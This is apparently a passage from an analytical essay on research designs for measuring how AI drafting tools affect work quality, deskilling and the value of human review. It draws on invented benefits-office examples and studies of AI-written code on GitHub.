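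At the upper end of the confidence interval, the permissive rule raised scores by 0.071 points. Dividing that by 0.69, the survey's figure for AI use, gives an effect of AI use of at most about 0.1 points, which would hardly matter, but using Pangram's figure of 0.128 gives about 0.55, which could easily decide whether a paper is accepted. Neither figure is quite right, because survey respondents chose to answer and came from the whole conference, while Pangram makes mistakes and can't detect someone who used AI only to understand the paper. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the choice of rule made little difference to scores, but weaker evidence that AI use made little difference.

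The result concerns the assistance effect of limited help with reading and polishing. It has no bearing on the review effect, because no group of AI-written reports went to authors without a person checking them. A benefits office that banned its drafting tool for a random half of claims would also have trouble establishing who had worked without AI, because its logs would record use of the official tool but not of a chatbot on a phone.

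### People who lose AI are not people who never had it

Even if officials obeyed perfectly, H would still have a problem, because using AI can change how they write without it. An official may forget the rules on part-time work because the model always supplied them, or may learn better ways to explain a refusal.

There is evidence that using AI can make people either worse or better at working without it. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on the risks of AI to human skills, describes a study in which doctors performed colonoscopies substantially less well after continuous exposure to AI assistance. The study randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without AI, but the comparison of doctors before and after exposure wasn't randomized, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed to the decline. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of customer-support agents whose software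 suggested replies, found that agents were still more productive during software outages than they had been before they had AI. The improvement was largest among those who had followed the suggestions most closely.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, provide definitions that keep these possibilities apart. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the way people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm. They define four effects, each of which compares the same decision under two different histories. Suppose that a year after the benefits office bought its tool, the share of correct letters would be:

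- 80% if officials had never had AI
- 88% if they got it today for the first time
- 85% if they had used it all year and still had it
- 72% if they had used it all year and lost it today

| Effect | Calculation with the invented figures | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 85 − 80 = +5 points | Using AI throughout, compared with never having it |
| Immediate | 88 − 80 = +8 points | Getting AI for the first time today |
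| Habituation | 85 − 88 = −3 points | Having AI today after a year of using it, compared with having it for the first time |
| Skilling | 72 − 80 = −8 points | Working without AI today after a year of using it, compared with never having had it |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and the habituation effect, here 8 − 3 = 5. A one-day trial would show a gain of 8 points and miss the later decline. Officials might check less carefully as they come to trust the drafts, or they might tire of poor suggestions and ignore the good ones too. The figures fit either explanation, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing people as well. An office might respond to over-trust with regular training, or offer drafts only for the kinds of claim where they help most.

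Now suppose everyone in the office uses AI, and researchers take it away from a random half of the officials for a day. They will find 85% correct letters with AI and 72% without, a gain of 13 points. Adding and subtracting the 80% that nobody can observe any more shows what this figure contains:

85 − 72 = (85 − 80) − (72 − 80) = 5 − (−8) = 13

In general, withdrawing AI from habitual users identifies:

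global effect − skilling effect

Of the 13 points measured, 5 are the true gain from having the tool and 8 are skill that officials lost because they had it. The withdrawal experiment cannot separate the two. The result would still be 13 points if the tool had no overall effect and officials had lost 13 points of skill. Withdrawal can also understate the gain. If a year with AI had taught officials enough to get 83% right on their own, it would suggest a gain of only 2 points.

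The 13 points are still useful to a manager who wants to know what would happen if the tool stopped working tomorrow, but they are a poor guide for an agency deciding whether to buy it.

Hiding drafts in a random half of each official's claims, as in silent generation, can lead to a similar error. The letters written without a draft then come from officials who have used AI on other claims. If half as much exposure produces half of each change, officials would get 76% right without a draft and 86.5% with one, an apparent gain of 10.5 points. Wang and Baiocchi prove that this kind of design is biased whenever results steadily improve or worsen as people get more assistance. The bias should be small in the first few weeks, before habits form, so an agency that wants to use silent generation should do it early.

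### Starting and stopping AI at random times

Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that can estimate all four effects. Each official receives one of several schedules at random. Some officials have AI throughout and some never have it. Others begin without it and start in a randomly chosen month, or begin with it and stop in a randomly chosen month. In June, for example, researchers would estimate:

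- the global effect from officials who have had AI every month so far and those who have never had it
- the immediate effect from those starting in June and those who have never had it
- the habituation effect from those who have had it every month so far and those starting in June
- the skilling effect from those who stopped in June and those who have never had it

Officials who will start in August count as "never had it" in June, so the trial can use their results both before and after they start. Comparing officials within the same month also keeps events that affect everyone, such as a surge in difficult claims, from distorting the results.

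The main drawback is the number of people required. A trial with 12 periods has 24 possible schedules, so it needs at least 24 officials, and considerably more for a precise estimate. If the agency cares only about the global effect, it will get a better estimate from the same staff by giving half of them AI throughout and the other half none.

Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays the same during the trial and makes a single recommendation. They think the same ideas apply to language models, but their formal results don't cover them. If a vendor updated the model during the trial, it would be difficult to tell whether officials had become used to the AI or the drafts had changed. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that one official's use of AI doesn't affect another's decisions, which would be false if colleagues copied each other's paragraphs.

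The trial needs officials who have never used AI. An agency can run the trial before it buys an AI tool, but an office where everyone already uses one has nobody to put on the "never" schedule. New recruits may not help, since many will have used AI at school or in their last job.

Such an office could instead withdraw AI for longer and see whether people recover. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study, asked knowledge workers to spend four days without language models and found gaps in how they worked. Four days may be long enough to reveal what people rely on AI to do, but too short for them to relearn how to do it themselves. Suppose accuracy in the invented office falls to 72% on the first day without AI and climbs to 79% after three months. That would suggest that much of the loss was temporary and that the 13-point figure was far too high. It would not prove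 that officials were as accurate as they would have been if they had never used AI, and some of the improvement might come from three more months of experience.

### Bans and outages

Sometimes people lose access to AI without any researcher arranging it. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on April 1, 2023, and Italians regained access in late April. Two economists compared software developers in Italy with those in nearby countries before and after the ban, and reached very different conclusions in two versions of the work.

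The earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), used data on over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of some software fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. But three broader measures of their activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for users without an affiliation. Releases were also rare, falling from about 2.4% of users on a given day to about 1.2%.

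Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced that version with a study of more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison countries. They found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of work, except that slightly fewer users closed an issue, which usually means fixing a reported problem. Less experienced users did better during the ban. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.

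ChatGPT may have been giving beginners wrong answers that they couldn't recognise. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were incorrect and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Kreitmeir and Raschky can't rule out that ChatGPT simply distracted beginners. They also measured experience by the age of a GitHub account, so a veteran programmer who joined GitHub recently would count as a beginner.

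Neither version measures the effect of working without AI, because the ban covered only ChatGPT and developers could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard. Many could also evade the block with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and Google searches for such networks jumped in Italy. The comparison is therefore another intention-to-treat estimate, and it is unknown how many people used ChatGPT before the ban or how many stopped. It covers four working days on each side, a period that *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of language models and software development, also describes as short.

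A similar ban today would measure something different even if everyone obeyed it. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy blocked it, so developers had little time to gain or lose skills from using it. The skilling effect was probably small, so withdrawing ChatGPT would have come close to measuring the global effect of that early model. A ban in 2026 would affect people with up to three and a half years of practice, so the skilling effect could be large.

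Outages are shorter than bans but happen more often, so researchers can average over many of them. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) studies share trading during 21 complete ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. For each share, it compares trading in each five-minute interval of an outage with trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. This controls for differences between shares and for the usual changes in trading over the day. A benefits office could use its own records to compare letters written during an outage between 10 and 11 on a Tuesday with letters written in the same hour on earlier days.

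The office would have to group claims by when they reached an official, not when the official finished them. During an outage, officials might handle the easy claims by hand and leave the rest until the tool came back. The letters finished without AI would then look unusually good because the claims were simple. Some officials would also switch to another company's model. An hour without a familiar tool also causes confusion that would disappear if people had a week to prepare.

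Under ideal conditions, an outage or a ban among habitual users identifies the global effect minus the skilling effect, as a planned withdrawal does. *Generative AI at Work* could go further because it had records of each agent's productivity from before AI arrived. Comparing an agent during an outage with the same agent before AI gives an estimate of the skilling effect, if researchers can account for the experience the agent would have gained anyway. An agency about to buy a drafting tool should first record how its officials perform without one, because it won't be able to collect that information later.

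An AI outage can't be used to measure the effect of review, because no AI drafts go out unreviewed while the tool is down. That would require reviewers to be absent while the AI kept producing drafts. For example, if an office automatically sent low-risk letters that nobody had reviewed within two days, a strike or snowstorm that kept reviewers at home would allow a comparison of reviewed and unreviewed drafts. The comparison would be useful only if the event didn't also change which claims arrived or how claimants responded.

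### Rollouts after the last office has joined

A staggered rollout includes a group working without AI only until the last office joins. In the invented agency, the southern offices were that group until June. Researchers can still calculate a number from later data, but they may misinterpret it.

Suppose both regions would make 12 errors per 100 letters without the tool. The tool prevents three of these errors when officials first get it, but only two after three months, because officials check less carefully by then.

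| Invented errors per 100 letters | March to May | June to August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (tool from March) | 9 | 10 | 1 more |
| South (tool from June) | 12 | 9 | 3 fewer |

The spring figures give the right answer, since the north made three fewer errors than the south. The same calculation would give the wrong answer if researchers used the north as the comparison group when the south adopted the tool in June. The south's errors fell by three while the north's rose by one, so difference-in-differences gives −3 − 1 = −4. The tool never prevented four errors in either region, and the extra one appears only because the tool was becoming less useful in the north.

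Baker (2019), in *Difference-in-Differences Methodology*, explains that when a dataset has no untreated group, the usual regression rests entirely on these differences in timing. Some of its comparisons are sound, such as the one from spring, but others count offices that already have the tool as untreated. Newer methods avoid the unsound comparisons but still need a comparison group. de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, in *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects*, show that their estimates of a policy's effects over time are unbiased if trends would have been parallel without the treatment and at least one group never receives it. Without such a group, the agency can estimate the tool's effect in its first three months but not in its second year, when habits would matter most.

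Comparing adopters with people who adopt later can also mislead if people choose when to adopt. *Coding Beyond Your Training* (Quispe, 2026) followed 5,838 developers on GitHub for 28 months and compared those who had started using Claude Code with those who would start later. After their first contribution with Claude Code, developers submitted 41 more batches of changes a month and used 0.83 more programming languages. But a developer might try Claude Code because she has just begun a big project in an unfamiliar language, and her activity would then rise whether or not the tool helped. Developers in the comparison group might also have been using other AI tools, which the study didn't count as adoption.

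Even if every office has the tool, some may hardly use it. De Chaisemartin, Ciccia and colleagues (2024), in *Difference-in-Differences Estimators When No Unit Remains Untreated*, propose using such offices as a substitute for the missing untreated group. Their method requires data from a period before anyone had the treatment. Suppose that after the rollout, most offices start between 30% and 90% of their letters from an AI draft, but a few start less than 3% that way. If researchers can treat errors in those few offices as a guide to what would have happened everywhere without the tool, they can compare the other offices with them to estimate the assistance effect for each additional letter that starts from a draft.

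Offices that don't use the tool may not be a fair comparison, because somebody chose not to use it there. They might handle unusual claims that the model drafts badly, or have experienced staff whose error rates were already following a different trend. Researchers can check whether error rates in the two groups of offices moved in parallel before the rollout. Officials in the offices without the tool might also learn phrases and habits from the few AI drafts they do see.

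The agency doesn't need a human-only group if it staggers changes to the review instead of the tool. For example, it might stop reviewing letters that only confirm a change of address, in the north in March and in the south in June. Both regions would use AI drafts throughout, so comparing them during those three months would show the effect of review on that kind of letter. This would work just as well in an office where nobody remembers how to write a letter without AI.

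### Sending drafts to different reviewers

Reviewers can also be compared with each other, which doesn't require a group that works without AI. Many offices already assign drafts in rotation, so different reviewers get similar drafts. If every reviewer approved everything, their letters would all contain the same share of errors, apart from chance. A real difference between reviewers therefore shows that at least some of them are changing the outcome.

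Reviewers who are equally accurate can have very different observed error rates. Suppose 20 reviewers handle 100 letters each, and all have a true error rate of 10%. The best and worst observed rates would typically differ by about 11 percentage points by chance alone. Researchers should test whether the whole group varies more than chance would predict before they draw conclusions about individuals. They should also group letters by the reviewer who was first in line for each one, because reviewers may swap difficult drafts.

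Comparing two reviewers means comparing one reviewed letter with another, so the difference measures neither the assistance effect nor the review effect. To estimate the review effect, researchers also need to know what results a reviewer who changed nothing would have had. The mid-Atlantic bail study solved a similar problem by extending the trend across judges to one who would release everyone. With AI drafts, researchers can extend the trend across reviewers to one who never edits, because that reviewer's final letters would be the AI drafts.

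Suppose a lenient reviewer edits 20% of drafts, and 9% of the letters sent after their review are wrong. A strict reviewer edits 60%, and 7% are wrong. The error rate is half a percentage point lower for every 10-point increase in the share of drafts edited. Extending this trend to zero editing gives an estimated error rate of 10% for unreviewed drafts. By this estimate, the lenient reviewer prevents one error per 100 letters and the strict reviewer prevents three. The office can make this estimate without deliberately sending unreviewed letters.

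The calculation treats strictness as a single scale, on which a strict reviewer makes all the edits a lenient one would make and then some more. Bail judges choose between release and detention, and even they differed in skill at the same release rate. Reviewers of a text can be strict about quite different things. Suppose Anna checks facts and ignores style, while Ben rewrites clumsy sentences and seldom opens the file:

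| Invented reviewer | Drafts edited | Letters wrong after review | True review effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 5% | 5 fewer errors per 100 |
| Ben | 60% | 9% | 1 fewer error per 100 |

The unreviewed drafts contain 10 errors per 100 letters, and both reviewers reduce that number. But Ben edits three times as many drafts as Anna and leaves more errors, so a line through their two results shows errors rising with editing. Extending the line to zero editing gives an estimated error rate of 3% for unreviewed drafts, instead of the actual 10%. Researchers would wrongly conclude that Anna adds two errors per 100 letters and Ben adds six, and they would recommend less review.

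Researchers can do better by measuring several kinds of strictness at once, such as how often each reviewer changes a fact, the decision or only the wording. They should also measure how long each reviewer takes, since delay can harm claimants. For each draft, they should calculate these measures from the reviewer's other drafts, so that an unusually bad draft doesn't affect both the reviewer's measured strictness and the outcome it is used to explain. Every additional measure requires more reviewers. If the reviewers who check facts most carefully are also the slowest, researchers may be unable to separate the benefit of their corrections from the harm of the delay, even in a large office.

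Raters can test the prediction for a reviewer who never edits by counting the errors in a random sample of stored, unedited drafts. In Anna and Ben's office, the prediction would be 3% and the raters would find 10%, so the researchers would know that their single scale was wrong. If the two figures agreed, the office could be somewhat more confident in using the same method for appeals or late rent, which raters can't judge by reading a draft. The method could still be wrong about appeals, since Ben's kinder sentences might matter more there than Anna's corrected dates.

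## What can be learned about the review of AI-written code?

Software teams routinely keep records that most benefits offices lack. They store code in a version control system, which saves each batch of changes, called a commit, with its date and author. On sites such as GitHub, a developer proposes a change to a project by opening a pull request. Colleagues can comment on particular lines, ask for corrections and approve the request, and someone then merges the change into the project. If it causes trouble, anyone with permission can revert it, which undoes the change but keeps it in the history.

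When an AI agent opens a pull request on its own, the code's history can include the AI draft (A), the final version (F), the edits in between, the reviewers' comments and any later reversal. *AIDev* (2026) is a public dataset of AI agents' work on GitHub. For projects with more than 100 stars, a measure of popularity, it includes all comments on individual lines, the changes in each commit and a full timeline.

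Researchers can also rebuild a program without the reviewer's edits and test both versions, whereas they can't go back and send a claimant the unedited letter. This would measure part of the review effect without exposing users to unreviewed code. The tests should come from someone who knows the task but has seen neither version. Tests based on bugs that users reported would make review look useless, because users only encounter the bugs that reviewers missed.

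### Who reviewed the draft first?

The record is less complete when a developer works alongside the agent. If she finds mistakes in two drafts of a function and uploads the third, she is the first reviewer, but version control may not record the rejected drafts. Comparing the uploaded version with the merged one then measures only what later reviewers changed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study in which nearly half of the merged pull requests from Claude Code needed human revision first. That count would not include any corrections developers made before uploading.

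Automated tests also filter the drafts. An agent can run a project's tests and keep rewriting until they pass, so human reviewers see only drafts that passed. If the tests improve, reviewers will have fewer faults to find, and the review effect may shrink even if they read as carefully as before. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises research showing that failing tests are also a common reason for rejection, so a draft may be rejected without a person having judged it to be bad.

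The reviewer of AI-written code may also be an AI. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared pull requests by agents and by people in the same projects. Among the agents' requests with a recorded review, 58% had comments only from AI tools, 34% from both people and AI, and 8% only from people. People may have read some of the requests without human comments, since a project's maintainers can inspect code without leaving a comment.

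About 26% of the human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an agent. If a reviewer finds a bug and tells the agent to fix it, the resulting commit carries the agent's name, so a count of edits by author would miss the reviewer's contribution. The commit would look much the same if an AI reviewer had found the bug. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to link each edit to the comment that prompted it. Even then, they would miss careful reading that led to no comment, which is the kind of work the offloading score is meant to count.

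### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

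That increase also reflects other changes at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He et al. used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in each developer's output after she started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level, given how much developers had used it by April 2026.

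The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He et al. argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The comparison group was also shrinking, much as it did in METR's second study. Of the 113 developers with no recorded use of the company's AI tools, 36 had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written.

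Meanwhile, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The mix of reviews changed as follows.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
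| A review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

If the percentages apply to the same periods as the growth in volume, the number of requests with a human comment rose even though their share fell. Out of every 100 earlier requests, 39 had a human comment and 11 had no recorded human review. For each of those 100 requests, there were 3.1 in the later period. Of the resulting 310, about 65 had a human comment and 99 had no recorded human review, so the number without review grew about ninefold.

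He and colleagues also compared AI-labelled requests with other requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the June 2025 announcement, the AI-labelled requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to be merged or closed after the first human review, but they didn't go through more rounds of review. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

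Elapsed time is a poor measure of how closely anyone read the code. If a reviewer looks at a request for two minutes on Monday and two minutes on Tuesday, the record shows a day of review. Late in the study, the company began approving some requests automatically, which shortened the average wait without anyone reading faster. Requests with written human comments stayed slow, and in 2026 the slowest tenth of them took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge, up from about 63 hours before the surge.

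As in the benefits office's log, a silent approval doesn't show whether anyone read the draft. The typical reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. That suggests shallower review, but the drafts may have needed fewer comments.

### What a flat revert rate can hide

He et al. found no rise in the revert rate and take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that many defects don't lead to reverts. A flat revert rate is even weaker evidence about how well reviewers are doing than about the quality of the code.

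If a team reverts 5% of its merged changes, it will revert 5 when it merges 100 and about 10 when it merges 209. The revert rate is the same, but the team has twice as many failures to deal with. The invented figures below show several ways to arrive at that rate, assuming that reviewers repair the faults they find and every change is eventually merged.

| Invented case, per 100 merged changes | Drafts with a serious fault | Faults removed in review | Faults left after review | Changes reverted |
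|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same drafts and same review as before AI | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Better drafts, weaker review | 7 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Even better drafts, useless review | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Same drafts, useless review, half the faults unnoticed | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The effect of review ranges from five fewer faults to zero. In the last case, the code became worse but the revert rate did not change, which could happen if fewer people read the code and so fewer notice its faults.

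Rapid growth can distort the rate further, because He and colleagues measured the share of all pull requests that were themselves reverts. Suppose a team merges 100 changes in March and 150 in April, and reverts 5% of each month's changes a month later. In April it will make 5 reverts alongside 150 new changes, so the apparent rate will be 5 out of 155, or 3.2%. Following each month's changes for the same number of days avoids this problem.

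To tell whether the drafts or the review had improved, the company would need to measure the faults in both the drafts and the merged versions. Engineers could test a random sample of each from before and after the surge, without knowing which was which. If the drafts had improved and the difference in faults between drafts and merged versions had narrowed, weaker review would be the more likely explanation. For developers who work alongside an agent, the company would also have to save the drafts that those developers see before they upload anything. Incident reports would help find faults that developers repaired without reverting the original change.

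He and colleagues looked for later repairs. In the seven days after an AI-labelled request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after other requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a request for a new feature, so most of the difference seems to come from the author being busier. The remaining gap could easily be chance (p = 0.78). The check can't show whether the bug fix repaired the earlier change, and it leaves out repairs by the author's colleagues.

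The merge rate isn't much more informative. He and colleagues describe it as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. At those rates, 9 of 100 requests would have gone unmerged at first, and about 31 of 209 later. Reviewers may have stopped more bad drafts, but developers may also have abandoned more experiments. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on a manual inspection of 717 requests, warns that a rejection may reflect a project's workflow or a decision that nobody wrote down.

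### More code, but few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) asked how much of the extra code written with AI reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer who hadn't. They took the comparison developer's activity from exactly a year earlier, because a developer with no public sign of AI use might still be using it privately.

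The table shows their estimates for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, while an interactive agent edits files under the developer's supervision.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

When Demirer and colleagues combined these tools with agents that work on their own, they estimated a 180% increase in commits but only a 30% increase in releases. They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks, including review. This is plausible, but the study counted pull requests when developers opened them, so most of the decline in the table comes before a colleague would normally review the code. With autocomplete, releases and pull requests increased by almost the same percentage, so there is little sign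 of a bottleneck at formal review.

With interactive agents, the effect falls from 65% for requests to 20% for releases, and slow review could explain part of the drop. Teams could also be putting more changes into each release or spending longer on testing. The release figures also come from a smaller group, because the study had to leave out developers who made no releases in the weeks before adoption.

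None of this measures the review effect. Releases would lag behind commits whether reviewers were stopping dangerous code or leaving sound code in a queue for weeks. The study's economic model can't show which explanation is right, because it assumes that AI output is worth nothing without human review unless a stage is fully automated. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from app ratings and downloads.

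He and colleagues had data on reviews, but they didn't compare the same code before and after review. Both studies estimate how much more people produce with AI, which is an assistance effect on quantity.

### What happens after the merge?

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) examined whether merged code later needed repair. They used AIDev to compare pull requests by five AI agents with those by people in the same popular projects. They first looked for a later bug fix that changed at least one of the same files within 30 days. Two of the researchers then judged whether the second change repaired the first in a sample of these pairs, and a language model judged the rest. In a later check, 90% of the repairs the model identified were genuine, for both agents' code and people's code.

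In the period covering both groups, 74 of 2,012 merged agent requests (3.7%) had a verified fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 human requests (2.3%). Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' code as for humans' code (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

This is good evidence that merged agent code got more repairs, but it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from worse code. Agents and people may have worked on different tasks. Fixing a small fault may also take less effort when an agent can do it, and the same agent opened 69.6% of the fixes to agents' code. The comparison also looks at code after whatever review it received, so it can't show how many faults reviewers had already removed.

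The ranking of the agents depends on how failure is measured. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) also used AIDev, but measured how often changes were reverted within 90 days of a merge. The rate was 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% for people and 14.5% for the agent Devin. Codex did much better than people on this measure, but in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study it had the highest rate of verified fixes (5.5%) among the five agents.

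The two studies used different sets of projects and follow-up periods. Kraishan's measure of reverts is also loose, because it counts any commit that looks like a revert and touches the request's most-changed file, even if that commit undid someone else's work. A change to a file that many people edit could therefore look unreliable, whoever wrote it.

Kraishan's figures also show why comparing reviewed with unreviewed code can mislead. Only 5.4% of Codex's requests had review records, compared with 51.2% of those from GitHub Copilot's agent. But Copilot's revert rate was 12.5%, about twice that of Codex. The more likely reason is that the agents got different kinds of work and people looked harder at changes they thought were risky, not that review makes code worse. A study of unreviewed merges would need cases where something unrelated to risk determined whether a change got a reviewer.

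### Could repository rules provide a comparison?

A project's own rules might supply that reason. GitHub lets a project require approval before anyone merges a change and name the people who must approve changes to particular files. The studies above didn't use these rules to estimate the effect of review, so what follows is a proposal.

Suppose a company lets agents merge code as soon as it passes the tests. In March it starts requiring human approval for changes to its payments code, but not for changes to its search code. Researchers could count serious faults per 100 merged changes in each part, before and after the new rule.

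| Invented faults per 100 merged changes | Before March | After March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments code (new approval rule) | 8 | 4 | 4 fewer |
| Search code (no rule) | 6 | 5 | 1 fewer |

The rule prevented three faults per 100 changes according to the difference-in-differences estimate, assuming the two parts would have followed parallel trends without it. That assumption would be doubtful if the company introduced the rule after an unusually bad month for payments, since faults there would probably have fallen the next month anyway. Researchers should also check whether developers moved code out of the payments folder to avoid the wait.

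The rule has to require approval from a person. If an AI tool can give the approval, or if the payments team already read every change informally, the estimate will mostly reflect something other than human review. New reviewers may also find and fix old faults, which would make the payments code look worse just as human review began. Raters could avoid this by testing random samples of merged code from both parts, whether or not anyone had reported a problem.

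A size-based rule, such as requiring a second approval for changes of more than 200 lines, would create a cutoff like the $5,000 one for benefit claims. The line limit would be easier to avoid, though, because a developer can have an agent split a 300-line change in two within seconds.

Random selection would avoid these problems. A company that already approves some agent-written changes automatically could send a random half of them to a human reviewer. If the company reverts 5% of the unreviewed changes and human review would reduce that to 4%, it would need about 6,700 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company that He and colleagues studied handled nearly 200,000 pull requests in 28 months, so a firm of that size could plausibly run such a trial. The company should save each change as it was before human review and follow both groups for the same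 length of time.
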